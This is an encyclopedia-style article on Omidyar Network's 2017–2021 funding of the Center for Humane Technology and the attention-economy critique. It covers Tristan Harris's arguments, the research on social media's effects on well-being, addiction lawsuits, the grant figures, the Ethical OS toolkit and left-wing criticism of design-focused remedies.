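# Omidyar Network's funding of the Center for Humane Technology and the attention-economy critique

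## The attention-economy critique and the evidence for it

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against technology designed to capture people's attention. It grew out of Time Well Spent, a campaign Tristan Harris began while a designer at Google, and took its present name in early 2018. CHT was founded on a critique of the attention economy, the market in which online services compete for users' time and mostly sell it to advertisers. Harris argues that this market rewards persuasive design, meaning features that change what users do, for example by prompting them to return or stay longer.

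Omidyar Network, which gave Time Well Spent $300,000 in September 2017, is the philanthropic investment firm that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. It has two legal parts. A limited liability company can put money into businesses as well as causes, and a private foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, makes charitable grants. Only the foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, Form 990-PF, which makes its money easier to trace.

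### The deck and the campaign

Harris came to the subject through a start-up, Apture, which put explanatory pop-ups on thousands of websites. *The Binge Breaker* (Bosker, 2016) describes him as torn between the company's aim of making facts easy to reach and pressure from publishers to keep visitors on their pages longer. Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris went to work on Inbox, Google's email app. He later told PBS that he heard colleagues discuss whether a phone should buzz for every new email, but not the larger question of when email improves anyone's life.

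In February 2013 Harris sent a few co-workers a 141-slide deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". Tens of thousands of Google employees eventually saw it. In the transcript Marsden reproduces in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, Harris argues that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook had more influence over how people spend their attention than any such group before them. He lists five human weaknesses that products can exploit. People are bad at predicting how long a distraction will take, they keep checking for unpredictable rewards, and they fear missing something important. They also act without thinking when acting is effortless, and give in more easily under stress.

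In 2013 Harris wanted Google to fix this from the inside. He wrote that start-ups were too small, whereas Google set the notification standards on more than half of the world's mobile phones. He wanted a team to set design ethics as another team had set the company's visual style, with notifications arriving in batches by default and temptations further out of reach. He also thought Google's incentives were favourable, since a search engine succeeds by answering people and letting them get on with their day. The transcript does not mention advertising, which became prominent in his argument after he left Google, around the start of 2016, to work on Time Well Spent. According to a Deutsche Telekom speaker biography, he called the industry's competition a "race to the bottom of the brain stem".

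### The argument, step by step

The attention-economy critique starts from an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, and their time is limited, so attention becomes scarce as information becomes plentiful.

The revenue of a service funded by advertising is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends on it, times the ads it shows per minute, times the price of an ad. If the other terms stay the same, ten per cent more minutes brings in ten per cent more money, so the company has a direct interest in how long people use the service. In a 2017 talk at Stanford, published by Stanford eCorner as *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, Harris told students to ignore mission statements about openness and connection and to look at what a company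 is beholden to.

Testing turns that interest into product decisions. To find out whether a red badge on an app's icon works better than a grey one, a team might show each version to a random group of users, count visits and minutes for a few weeks, and keep the version that does better. Choosing features or content by how much measurable use they produce is called engagement optimisation. After hundreds of such tests, a product can drift a long way towards whatever keeps people using it, even if nobody on the team wants compulsive use. Justin Rosenstein, an engineer who helped create Facebook's Like button, told The Guardian in October 2017, for *Our minds can be hijacked*, that people very commonly build things with the best of intentions and get "unintended, negative consequences".

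In the deck, Harris described competition for attention as an arms race and a tragedy of the commons: successful products compete by exploiting human weaknesses, so no single firm can stop without giving up growth. On this account, a video service that adds a pause between clips when its rivals do not will lose viewing time to them, and therefore revenue. The pressure does not come only from advertising. Fortune (2018) reports Harris telling an audience that Netflix, which then sold subscriptions and no ads, had a "stated goal" of eating into sleep.

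One objection to the critique is that people drop products they come to resent, so a company that plans for the long term should care how users feel about the time they spend. Defenders can answer that a test lasting a few weeks will miss resentment that takes a year to build, and that people stay on a network because their friends are there. The strength of the critique's argument about competition depends on how quickly dissatisfied users actually leave, which surely varies a good deal between a messaging app and a video site.

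### How the features are supposed to work

Harris took a class at Stanford with B. J. Fogg, who ran the university's Persuasive Technology Lab. Fogg studied how computers change behaviour and treated this as a design discipline with both good and bad uses. In his model, a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Someone who wants to exercise, has shoes by the door and gets a reminder will probably go for a run. The features that worry Harris fit this model well. Notifications are prompts, infinite scroll and autoplay raise ability by reducing effort to almost nothing, and unpredictable rewards and social approval supply motivation.

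Variable rewards get the most attention. Behavioural psychologists found that animals keep pressing a lever longest when the rewards come irregularly, and Harris compares pulling down to refresh an inbox with pulling the arm of a slot machine. Only an occasional refresh brings a message worth having, and since the user cannot tell which one will, every refresh is worth a try. Bosker reports that Harris thought of such methods as "hijacking techniques", the digital counterpart of adding sugar, salt and fat to junk food.

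A notification prompts a visit the user had not planned. Harris's example in the deck is a Facebook alert that someone has tagged a photo of you. He argues that you are really choosing whether to stop what you are doing and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook, though the choice appears to be only whether to see a picture. Fear of missing out makes alerts hard to ignore, since any of them might be the important one.

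Infinite scroll and autoplay remove stopping points, such as the bottom of a page or the end of an episode, where a person would otherwise decide whether to continue. When the next item loads by itself, continuing takes no action. Harris proposed putting a little friction back, and he pointed to Google's own kitchens as an example, which kept unhealthy snacks in jars and slightly out of sight.

Users judge how they stand with friends by the likes, comments and tags they receive. This social approval arrives at irregular intervals, so it is also a variable reward. The usual concern is about teenagers. In 2018, Harris spoke of 100 million of them looking through hundreds of photos of their friends "having fun without them".

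These accounts are plausible and have some basis in laboratory psychology. But an animal pressing a lever in a cage is very different from a person using a feed that also provides news, jobs and family photos, and the analogy alone cannot establish how large the effect is.

### Why minutes are a poor measure of value

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a company ranks by time. A feed has room for one more item and two candidates:

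| | Minutes the user spends | User's later rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 2 |
| Item B | 4 | 8 |

Ranking by minutes spent puts item A first, while ranking by what users say afterwards puts item B first. A company that counts minutes will record A as the greater success, and if it trains its ranking software on that record, the software will select more items like A.

The time people spend on something is some evidence that they like it, and if time and ratings always rose together, a system could select for either. But people also spend longer on a video that withholds its ending or an argument they cannot leave alone, while a good answer to a simple question takes only seconds to read. The harder a system selects for minutes, the more such videos and arguments it promotes. Ratings are flawed too, because few people give them and some will mark down a silly video they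 enjoyed because they think they ought to have been reading. Even so, ratings record the user's judgement, which a count of minutes does not, and the name Time Well Spent was meant to express that difference.

Item A's low score shows regret, but not that the ten minutes harmed anyone. Design can increase use without users minding, and users can regret hours that did them no measurable harm, so claims about increased use, regret and harm each need their own evidence.

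### Does design raise use?

Companies' own tests would settle this, but most of them stay private. The best public evidence comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) took random groups from samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and replaced their ranked feeds with chronological ones. Over three months those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so ranking does raise use. The experiment doesn't show how much infinite scroll or a red badge adds, or whether people stayed longer because the ranked feed was more compulsive or because it was better.

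### Do users regret it?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied self-control in smartphone use in *Digital Addiction*. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that logged use. They paid one randomly chosen group to cut down on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, as one would expect if use were partly habitual.

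Another group received no money for cutting down but was given a tool to limit their own future use. They used it, and over 12 weeks their time fell by 22 minutes a day, about 16 per cent. People without self-control problems have little reason to set such limits. From a model fitted to these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the 22-minute drop was measured directly, and it seems the strongest single piece of evidence for Harris's claim that people's clicks are a bad guide to their wishes.

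In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would want to give up the service for four weeks. The median answer was about $100, which suggests that users valued Facebook and did not merely regret using it. Bursztyn, Handel, Jimenez and Roth (2023) qualified this interpretation in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a survey experiment on college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave together. If that is right, the amount people demand for quitting alone partly reflects how much they dislike being the only one missing.

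### Does the use harm them?

The 2020 study is also the standard experiment on well-being. It recruited 2,743 users through Facebook ads, and 61 per cent of them were willing to deactivate their accounts for less than $102. The study paid a random part of that group to do so for the four weeks around the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. An index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar measures improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Those who left also knew less about the news and held somewhat less polarised views on policy.

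A much larger trial found smaller effects in the same direction. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied roughly 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election, again in collaboration with Meta. The treatment group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the control group for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. An exploratory analysis, which deserves less confidence than the main result, found that women under 25 drove the Instagram effect.

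Participants in these trials knew whether they had quit and reported their own mood, so some of the gain may have come from expecting to feel better. They were also adults, while the public argument is largely about children.

The evidence on adolescents is mostly correlational. The best-known case that the link between technology use and well-being is tiny comes from *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019), which used three large surveys covering more than 350,000 young people. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so Orben and Przybylski ran the whole range of analyses instead of choosing one. Technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being.

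Twenge, Haidt, Joiner and Campbell (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* that this average obscures the problem because it pools television with social media and boys with girls. They found larger associations when they looked at girls' social media use separately. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't address another weakness of the survey data both sides use, which is that unhappy teenagers may go online more because they are unhappy.

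Another reply is that experiments on individuals can miss effects on a whole community, since someone who quits Facebook alone still lives among people who use it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing American colleges, where whole campuses gained access to Facebook at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college. The estimate is again small, and Facebook then had few of the features it now uses to hold attention. But it is causal evidence of some harm across a community. Small average harm to adults and students now looks reasonably well supported. Serious harm to a minority of young users is possible, but none of these studies can confirm it or rule it out.

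### Addictive design in court

American juries have begun to hear the same argument. Plaintiffs attack design partly because federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports more than 3,000 cases in a coordinated California proceeding and over 3,000 more in a federal one. Judges in both pick representative cases, called "bellwethers", to go to trial early so that the two sides can learn what the rest are worth.

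The first bellwether verdict came in Los Angeles in 2026. Jurors found Meta and Google negligent in designing and operating their platforms and held that the companies should have warned of the risk to young users, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). They awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360 reported in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and both companies have appealed.

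States have won far larger sums. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million in August. He compared the platforms' psychological harm to children to pollution from factories (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta has said it will appeal.

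Later that month, during a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12 billion. The rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to limit teenagers' access and notifications at night, offer them a chronological feed, hide like counts by default and prompt them to pause. Harris had asked for broadly similar changes in 2013, though nothing in the reported terms links them to him. Infinite scroll, perhaps the most familiar target of the critique, is missing from the settlement, as Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix.

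The claims of individuals and school districts continue, and few have reached a verdict. A bellwether trial due in July did not go ahead because TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled and the plaintiff dropped her case against Meta. In the next one, two teenagers blamed endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. That case ended on 2 November, when Snap became the last of four companies to settle. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that such settlements defeat the purpose of a sample. They also leave the companies' best defence largely untested. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska told Bansal that a plaintiff will struggle to show that a specific feature caused the harm. The well-being experiments offer limited help to a court deciding what happened to one person, because they estimate an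 average over thousands of people.

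## The grants from 2017 to 2021

Omidyar Network first funded Harris's work in September 2017, before anyone had run the deactivation trials or won a verdict over addictive design. His group did not yet have charitable status or its present name. Between then and 2021, Omidyar Network's foundation, Omidyar Network Fund, appears to have paid about $1.55 million in total. The foundation's tax return confirms the first $300,000. The figure for the other $1.25 million comes from secondary compilations of later returns.

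### The first grant

Axios' *Big money eyes the Big Tech debate*, from February 2018, describes a short-term grant meant to capitalise on growing interest in the negative effects of tech products. Harris's group could not yet take tax-deductible donations itself, so it used a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a project without charitable status. The sponsor was Reboot, the nonprofit behind the National Day of Unplugging. Reboot's executive director, David Katznelson, told Axios that the arrangement let the group accept deductible gifts while foundations were becoming interested in its work.

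Omidyar Network's *Form 990-PF Return of Private Foundation* for 2017 lists a $300,000 grant paid that year to Reboot, Inc., of New York, for the charitable purposes of "the Time Well Spent project". The entry gives no date and does not name Harris, so the month comes from Axios alone. But the sponsor, year and amount all match, so there is little doubt that this is the grant Axios reported.

A sponsor also makes a grant simpler for the foundation. When an American private foundation gives to an organisation that is not a public charity, it must track and report how the money is used. This rule applied to the grant to DotEveryone, a British group that promoted responsible technology, and the 2017 return shows that the group had spent $51,779 of it. Reboot was a public charity, so the return has no such entry for Time Well Spent and does not show how the $300,000 was spent.

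### The later payments

The grants list in a Form 990-PF records what a foundation paid during the calendar year, which can differ from what it promised. Omidyar Network Fund, for example, awarded DotEveryone $317,906 in November 2017 but paid only $242,906 of it that year. A separate list of grants approved but not yet paid shows $1,105,000 owed to the Anti-Defamation League's Center on Technology and Society at the end of 2017, and nothing owed to Reboot or CHT.

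That fits Axios's description of a short-term grant. Omidyar Network Fund could still have made a conditional promise of more, because it books a conditional grant only when the recipient has met the conditions, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2019.

InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's website profiling advocacy groups and their donors, lists $400,000 in 2020 to the "Center for Human Technology", surely a slip for CHT. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a funding profile built from tax filings, lists two grants for 2020 and 2021 with a total of $800,000. Subtracting the 2020 figure leaves $400,000 for 2021. Secondary compilations also show $450,000 in 2018 and nothing in 2019.

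| Year | Amount | Recipient | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $300,000 | Reboot, for Time Well Spent | The foundation's own return |
| 2018 | $450,000 | CHT | Secondary compilations |
| 2019 | None | | Secondary compilations |
| 2020 | $400,000 | CHT | InfluenceWatch |
| 2021 | $400,000 | CHT | Subtraction from Grantable's total |
| All years | $1,550,000 | | |

The 2018 figure is the least certain. Grantable's data start in 2020, so they cannot corroborate it, and without it the total falls to $1.1 million. InfluenceWatch is fairly reliable on amounts but less so on dates. Its yearly grant totals for 2018 and 2019 match the foundation's audited accounts to the dollar, but it lists net assets a year late, with the $528.1 million the foundation held at the end of 2017 under 2018. A similar error in the grants list would put a payment in the wrong year but would not change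 the total.

The reason for the gap in 2019 is unclear. Omidyar Network may have paused its support, or it may have paid for two years of work in 2018. There is clearer evidence that the funding ended after 2021. Grantable lists no later Omidyar payment, although its entries for other donors run to 2025, and CHT is not on Omidyar Network's published list of current investments, whose newest entry is from March 2024.

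The grants lists also omit in-kind help. In 2017 affiliated companies provided the foundation with staff, legal work and other services worth $39.9 million, which appear in a note to its tax return but not in the accounts. If Omidyar employees spent weeks helping CHT raise money, the firm would pay for their time, but it would not be listed as a grant.

### How large the sums were

These grants were small for the foundation. In 2017 its accounts recorded $83.9 million in grants, and it paid out $85.7 million in cash. Reboot's $300,000 is about 0.4 per cent of either figure. That year the foundation also paid $5 million to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, $500,000 for New York University's AI Now Initiative and $425,000 to Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grants Roundup* (2017) reports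 that in April Omidyar Network committed $100 million over three years to investigative journalism and to work against hate speech and misinformation.

The proportion is almost the same over the whole period. InfluenceWatch's totals for 2017 to 2020 and the 2021 expenses in Siviq's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* add up to about $414 million in spending. The $1.55 million in grants is just under 0.4 per cent of that.

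The money mattered much more to CHT. InfluenceWatch's *Center for Humane Technology* lists revenue of $894,347 and expenses of $570,886 for the fiscal year ending in June 2018, the first for which CHT filed a return. The next year, revenue more than tripled to $2,932,088 and expenses rose to $1,934,121.

The totals on CHT's return do not show how much of its first-year revenue of $894,347 came from Omidyar Network's $300,000. The foundation paid that money to Reboot, a separate charity with its own accounts. Reboot could have spent it directly on Time Well Spent's costs, in which case none of it was ever CHT revenue. Or it could have passed some or all of it on to CHT, probably after keeping a fee, as sponsors usually do. Anything CHT received from Reboot must be included in the $894,347, because CHT's net assets in June 2018 were exactly its revenue minus its expenses, which means it started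 the year with nothing.

If Reboot passed on everything, the grant made up 34 per cent of CHT's revenue. If it passed on nothing and held no other donations for the project, the campaign had $1,194,347 across the two organisations, and the grant was 25 per cent of that.

The reported 2018 payment is hard to place in CHT's accounts because the foundation reports by calendar year, while CHT's year runs from July to June, as Siviq's *Center for Humane Technology* shows. A payment of $450,000 in the spring of 2018 would have been half of CHT's first-year revenue, but the same payment in the autumn would have been 15 per cent of the second year's. Given both payments, Omidyar Network could have provided anything from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the campaign's money up to June 2018. It was clearly an important early donor, but these figures are not enough to work out its precise share.

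### Did the grant bring in other funders?

Paula Goldman, who led Omidyar Network's new Tech and Society Solutions Lab, told Axios in February 2018 that CHT wanted "a much larger tranche of funding" and that her organisation was helping to prepare the request. CHT was also talking to other possible donors, some with links to the tech industry and some traditional philanthropies, but Goldman declined to name them. She said she had "never seen this sort of situation before" and attributed the mix of donors to Harris's ability to speak to people inside and outside Silicon Valley.

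Two large foundations gave CHT money within about a year of the Reboot grant. The Ford Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* lists $100,000 in general support, approved in August 2018. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* describes a $125,000 planning grant from the next month for CHT to work with researchers on social media and democracy.

Larger grants came later. The Ford Foundation approved another $250,000 in November 2020 and doubled it in June 2022. For 2020 and 2021, Grantable lists $1 million from George Soros's Open Society network and $700,000 from the foundation of Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. Grantable's data begin in 2020, so either donor may have given earlier.

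Goldman's remarks are the best evidence that Omidyar Network helped to bring in these funders. Omidyar Network did more than give money, and a first grant from a well-known philanthropy can reassure a cautious programme officer elsewhere. The order of events is weaker evidence. CHT's tax exemption dates from June 2018, after which foundations could pay it directly as a charity. Ford's grant period began in July, so Ford might well have given its money that summer whatever Omidyar Network had done. Neither Ford's nor Hewlett's description of its grant mentions Omidyar Network. Harris was also attracting attention on his own, and had already appeared on the television programme 60 Minutes.

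CHT received $2,854,496 in contributions in the year to June 2019. The first Ford grant and the Hewlett grant total $225,000. Even if all of Omidyar Network's reported $450,000 also arrived that year, more than $2.1 million must have come from other sources. Goldman may have helped find some of those donors too, but there is no public evidence of it. Most likely, Omidyar Network kept the campaign going until it could receive money directly and made useful introductions, but much of the interest in funding Harris already existed.

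### Technology money and technology's critics

Axios noted in 2018 that technology giants had long funded nonprofits that shared their views, and that an unlikely mix of sources was now funding the companies' critics too. Omidyar's money came from technology. In December 2017 his foundation received $79.2 million in shares of PayPal, which eBay had owned until 2015. The shares made up about three-fifths of the contributions the foundation received that year.

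The concern applies even if no donor dictates conclusions. A small organisation with a few big funders soon learns which proposals they like, and someone who made a fortune in technology may be more comfortable with better design and voluntary standards than with lawsuits, taxes or breaking companies up. Goldman's account of what Omidyar Network wanted fits that concern fairly well. She spoke of "a new norm" under which companies would predict and avoid the social downsides of their products during design.

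Donors can also have commercial reasons to encourage criticism. Axios asked about airtime that Comcast and DirecTV had donated to Common Sense, the media watchdog running the "Truth About Tech" campaign with CHT. Internet providers and the big platforms had clashed over policy before, so donating airtime to the campaign would have looked like an attack on a rival. Common Sense replied that the airtime was for its broader work on digital well-being, and Comcast denied donating any to the campaign.

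The evidence counts against the first concern in Omidyar Network's case. Harris asked Google to redesign its products while he worked there in 2013, more than four years before the grant, so the funder did not create his interest in design. CHT's later positions also went well beyond design, and a donor hoping to protect the industry would have been unlikely to keep funding them. InfluenceWatch, which is hostile to the group, reports that CHT supported antitrust legislation and moratoriums on technologies such as facial recognition, and opposed the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

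Yet eBay and PayPal earn most of their money from transactions, so an attack on advertising-funded feeds does little financial harm to their shareholders. Omidyar therefore had little reason to soften CHT's criticism of Facebook, and the grants never tested the group's independence from him. Criticism of a company in which the funder had a stake would be a harder test. Omidyar Network acquired such a stake in 2024, when it led a group of philanthropies that invested in the AI company Anthropic, according to its *Who We Are*. Its recorded payments to CHT had stopped by then, so only the hope of future grants could have put pressure on the group.

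CHT also came to depend less on any one donor. Grantable lists $10 million from 61 funders between 2020 and 2025, including $800,000, or 8 per cent, from Omidyar Network Fund. Omidyar is therefore unlikely to have been able to steer the group in those years. The figures are weaker evidence against influence from technology wealth in general, because the largest listed source, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $1.9 million and mostly passes on gifts from individual donors, whom it does not have to name in its public returns.

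## How the critique entered Omidyar Network's work on responsible technology

In February 2018, five months after the grant to Reboot, Omidyar Network announced its Tech and Society Solutions Lab, led by Paula Goldman. She had previously led the firm's impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a financial return. According to Worth, her Harvard doctorate was on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. The Lab aimed to help technologists prevent, reduce and correct the harm their products do to society, preferably before release.

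The Lab worked largely through partners. Omidyar Network listed CHT first among them in a 2018 press release, ahead of Data for Democracy, the TechEquity Collaborative and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. That spring the Lab also joined six other foundations in funding academic research on Facebook's role in elections. Facebook agreed to share data with researchers chosen by an independent committee, and Omidyar Network told its supporters that the company would have no power to review or approve the results.

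### The Ethical OS toolkit

The Lab's best-known product was the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, a guide for people who build technology. The Lab made it with the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, and they released it on 7 August 2018. Goldman said industry standards for security risk had inspired it. Jane McGonigal of the Institute for the Future warned that Silicon Valley might otherwise fall into "Post-Traumatic Innovation", forever solving the problems of the past.

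The toolkit consists of fourteen scenarios about the long-term effects of technology, a checklist of eight "risk zones", and seven strategies for acting on what a team finds. The zones cover disinformation, addiction, economic inequality, algorithmic bias, state surveillance, the control and sale of data, users' trust and understanding, and hateful or criminal users (Coyote Communications, 2018).

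A product team starts with the scenarios, to get used to thinking several years ahead. It then picks the zones that matter most for its product and works through discussion questions, most of which have no right or wrong answers. A team building a video app for teenagers, for example, might choose the addiction zone, ask what very heavy use would look like, and decide to switch autoplay off at night. But the toolkit is voluntary, so the team could also hold the discussion and release the app unchanged.

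The full name of that zone is "Addiction & the Dopamine Economy", after a brain chemical involved in reward. The name combines the two halves of the attention critique, that people find some products hard to put down and that the market pays companies to make them so. Many people used such language by 2018, so the name alone does not show that the Lab drew on Harris. But CHT was the Lab's partner on this subject, and if his argument entered the toolkit anywhere, it was probably here.

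The toolkit offers no solution, however, to the problem Harris raised, that a company that gives up some of its users' time on its own will lose it to rivals. A start-up using the checklist has much less power to change that than Google had when Harris appealed to it in 2013.

Nearly 20 companies, schools and start-ups, including Mozilla and the start-up network Techstars, piloted Ethical OS. The pilots are evidence of interest, but not of changed products. In July 2020 Omidyar Network released a successor for workers at small and medium-sized companies, which Drinkwater (2020) described in *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack*. The successor kept six of the eight zones under similar names and replaced those on economic inequality and users' trust with "Exclusion" and "Outsized Power." Cool Hunting reports that the addiction card includes the question "How will we promote healthier behaviors?"

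Omidyar Network later doubted how far this approach could go. In *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future*, a position paper completed in September 2022, it complained that most companies with in-house ethicists and human-centred designers still looked at ethics through "a narrow product lens". It had learned from Ethical Explorer that getting them to take a broader view would be "a long road".

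### Standards and teaching

Omidyar Network also gave a grant to Doteveryone, the London think tank founded by Martha Lane Fox. Doteveryone planned to explore a trust mark that would show the public which companies met a set of standards for responsible technology. Unlike a private checklist, a mark that customers recognise gives companies a commercial reason to behave well. Doteveryone also planned to run a public campaign and work towards an independent body to help citizens look after their digital lives. Its announcement is about trust and accountability in general and does not mention attention or addiction. Google was already one of Doteveryone's main partners, and Doteveryone said Omidyar Network's money would not influence its work.

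Omidyar Network also wanted to reach engineers before they joined a company. In the 2022 paper, it argued that universities should teach young technologists to work with integrity and to think about communities as well as products. It cited the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, Mozilla's programme for bringing ethics into computer science degrees.

### How much came from Harris?

Omidyar Network's staff have given Harris little direct credit. In her interview with Axios, Goldman praised his skill as a communicator but did not attribute the Lab's approach to him. She said that Omidyar's donations already went beyond the public health questions he was raising.

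The clearest written trace of the critique is in *Unchecked Power* (2020), Omidyar Network's position paper on the big platforms. The paper lists seven kinds of harm, including "Addiction and damaging mental health effects of products". It links twice to CHT's own account of the problem, and one of the links appears to be attached to that item.

Other passages only resemble Harris's argument. The 2022 paper warns that designers can build apps to "hijack or manipulate our emotions and psychology". "Hijack" is a word closely associated with Harris, but by then many other people used it too. The Lab's interest in catching harm at the design stage also resembles his 2013 deck, but it equally resembles ordinary engineering practice, and Goldman named security standards as the model.

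There is better evidence for other causes. In January 2017, eight months before the grant to Reboot, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each put $10 million into a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (Johnson, 2017) quotes the founders' concern about hidden algorithms that affect the news people see, the loans they get and the jobs they do, but does not mention compulsive use. The founders wanted philosophers, faith leaders and policymakers to have a say in AI as well as engineers.

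Mike Kubzansky, who became managing partner in 2018, called the 2016 election "a wake-up call that the institutions of democracy are under threat" in *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019). Under him, the firm carried out its first strategic review in ten years, which left it more critical of both technology and capitalism. It cited misinformation, polarisation and foreign interference in elections as reasons for funding the Facebook research.

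The Lab may be older than the grant. *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters* (Pardes, August 2018) called it "a year-old initiative", which would mean it began in the summer of 2017. Consumer Reports' *Anamitra Deb*, a profile of a senior Omidyar Network manager, says the firm's strategy team incubated it. If both are right, the money for Harris was an early result of the Lab's thinking, not the Lab's origin.

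Harris could still have influenced Omidyar Network, since his ideas had been public for some time before the grant. But the firm clearly had its own reasons to worry about technology. Harris most likely helped add addiction to a list of concerns that the firm was already drawing up. Addiction was one of eight risk zones in 2018 and one of seven harms in 2020.

### Design or ownership

In May 2018 The Guardian published *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, in which Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made the main objection to this approach. They called Harris and his allies "tech humanists" and described Omidyar's Lab as "a related initiative". They accepted that technology companies design their products to be addictive, but regarded this as a symptom. In their view, a handful of corporations own the infrastructure of daily life, and surveillance, fake news and miserable warehouse jobs persist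 because they are profitable. If that is right, better designers cannot solve the problem. Tarnoff and Weigel wanted antitrust action, taxes, limits on the use of data, and alternatives under public or cooperative ownership, such as the municipal broadband service in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

They also objected to treating technology use as a matter of public health, because that puts experts in charge of deciding what is good for everyone else. For an autistic child, they argued, constant screen use may be a lifeline because it makes being around other people tolerable.

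Tarnoff and Weigel's most practical worry was that companies could adopt the critique without giving up much. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would aim for "time well spent", by which he meant more interaction with friends and less viral video. Time on the platform fell by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. Tarnoff and Weigel argued that this was good business. Messages and comments between friends reveal how close two people are, which helps Facebook choose which posts and ads to show them. They compared the company to Victorian factory owners who could no longer lengthen the working day and had to get more out of each hour.

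Advertising arithmetic supports them up to a point. If minutes fall by 5 per cent and nothing else changes, a rise of about 5.3 per cent in the price of an ad makes up the loss. Facebook took in $11.97 billion in the first quarter of 2018, nearly $600 million more than Wall Street expected. It could therefore afford the change, but this doesn't prove that richer data made up the lost revenue, because demand for online advertising may have been growing. Facebook also gave up 50 million hours of use a day, which is a lot if the change was only a slogan.

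Tarnoff and Weigel make a stronger case about who defined "time well spent." Harris had meant time that users themselves would endorse. Zuckerberg decided that it meant time with friends, and nobody outside Facebook could check whether users agreed.

The screen-time tools are a better example of adoption that required little of the companies. Apple and Google announced theirs in the middle of 2018, and Facebook and Instagram followed in early August. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018) called the result a marketing strategy. Deutsche Telekom's speaker biography presents the same events as Harris's achievements, and SHOOTonline credits his movement with pushing Apple and Google to act. Zuckerberg's choice of words makes the movement's influence on Facebook fairly clear, but its influence on Apple and Google, though plausible, is harder to establish.

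Such tools cost the companies little. Apple makes most of its money from selling devices, so it loses little if people use them less. A dashboard in Facebook's app leaves the feed as it was, so users have to resist it themselves. Such features can help, as the limit-setting tool that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested did reduce use, but they do not change the incentive that Harris was complaining about.

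### CHT's reply

Harris said much the same. On the day Facebook released its tools, he spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where he ignored the announcement and warned developers not to repeat the old web's harms in a new one. According to Quartz, he saw Facebook's advertising business model as the underlying problem.

He had made this argument before the Guardian essay appeared, for example in his 2017 talk at Stanford. A biography from the Institute for New Economic Thinking lists policy recommendations among Time Well Spent's aims, alongside design standards and education. So it was unfair to suggest he had overlooked how companies make money, but the criticism of his remedies was fairer. In 2018 CHT stated on its website that "humane design is the solution" and advised people to turn their screens grey, switch off notifications and charge their phones outside the bedroom.

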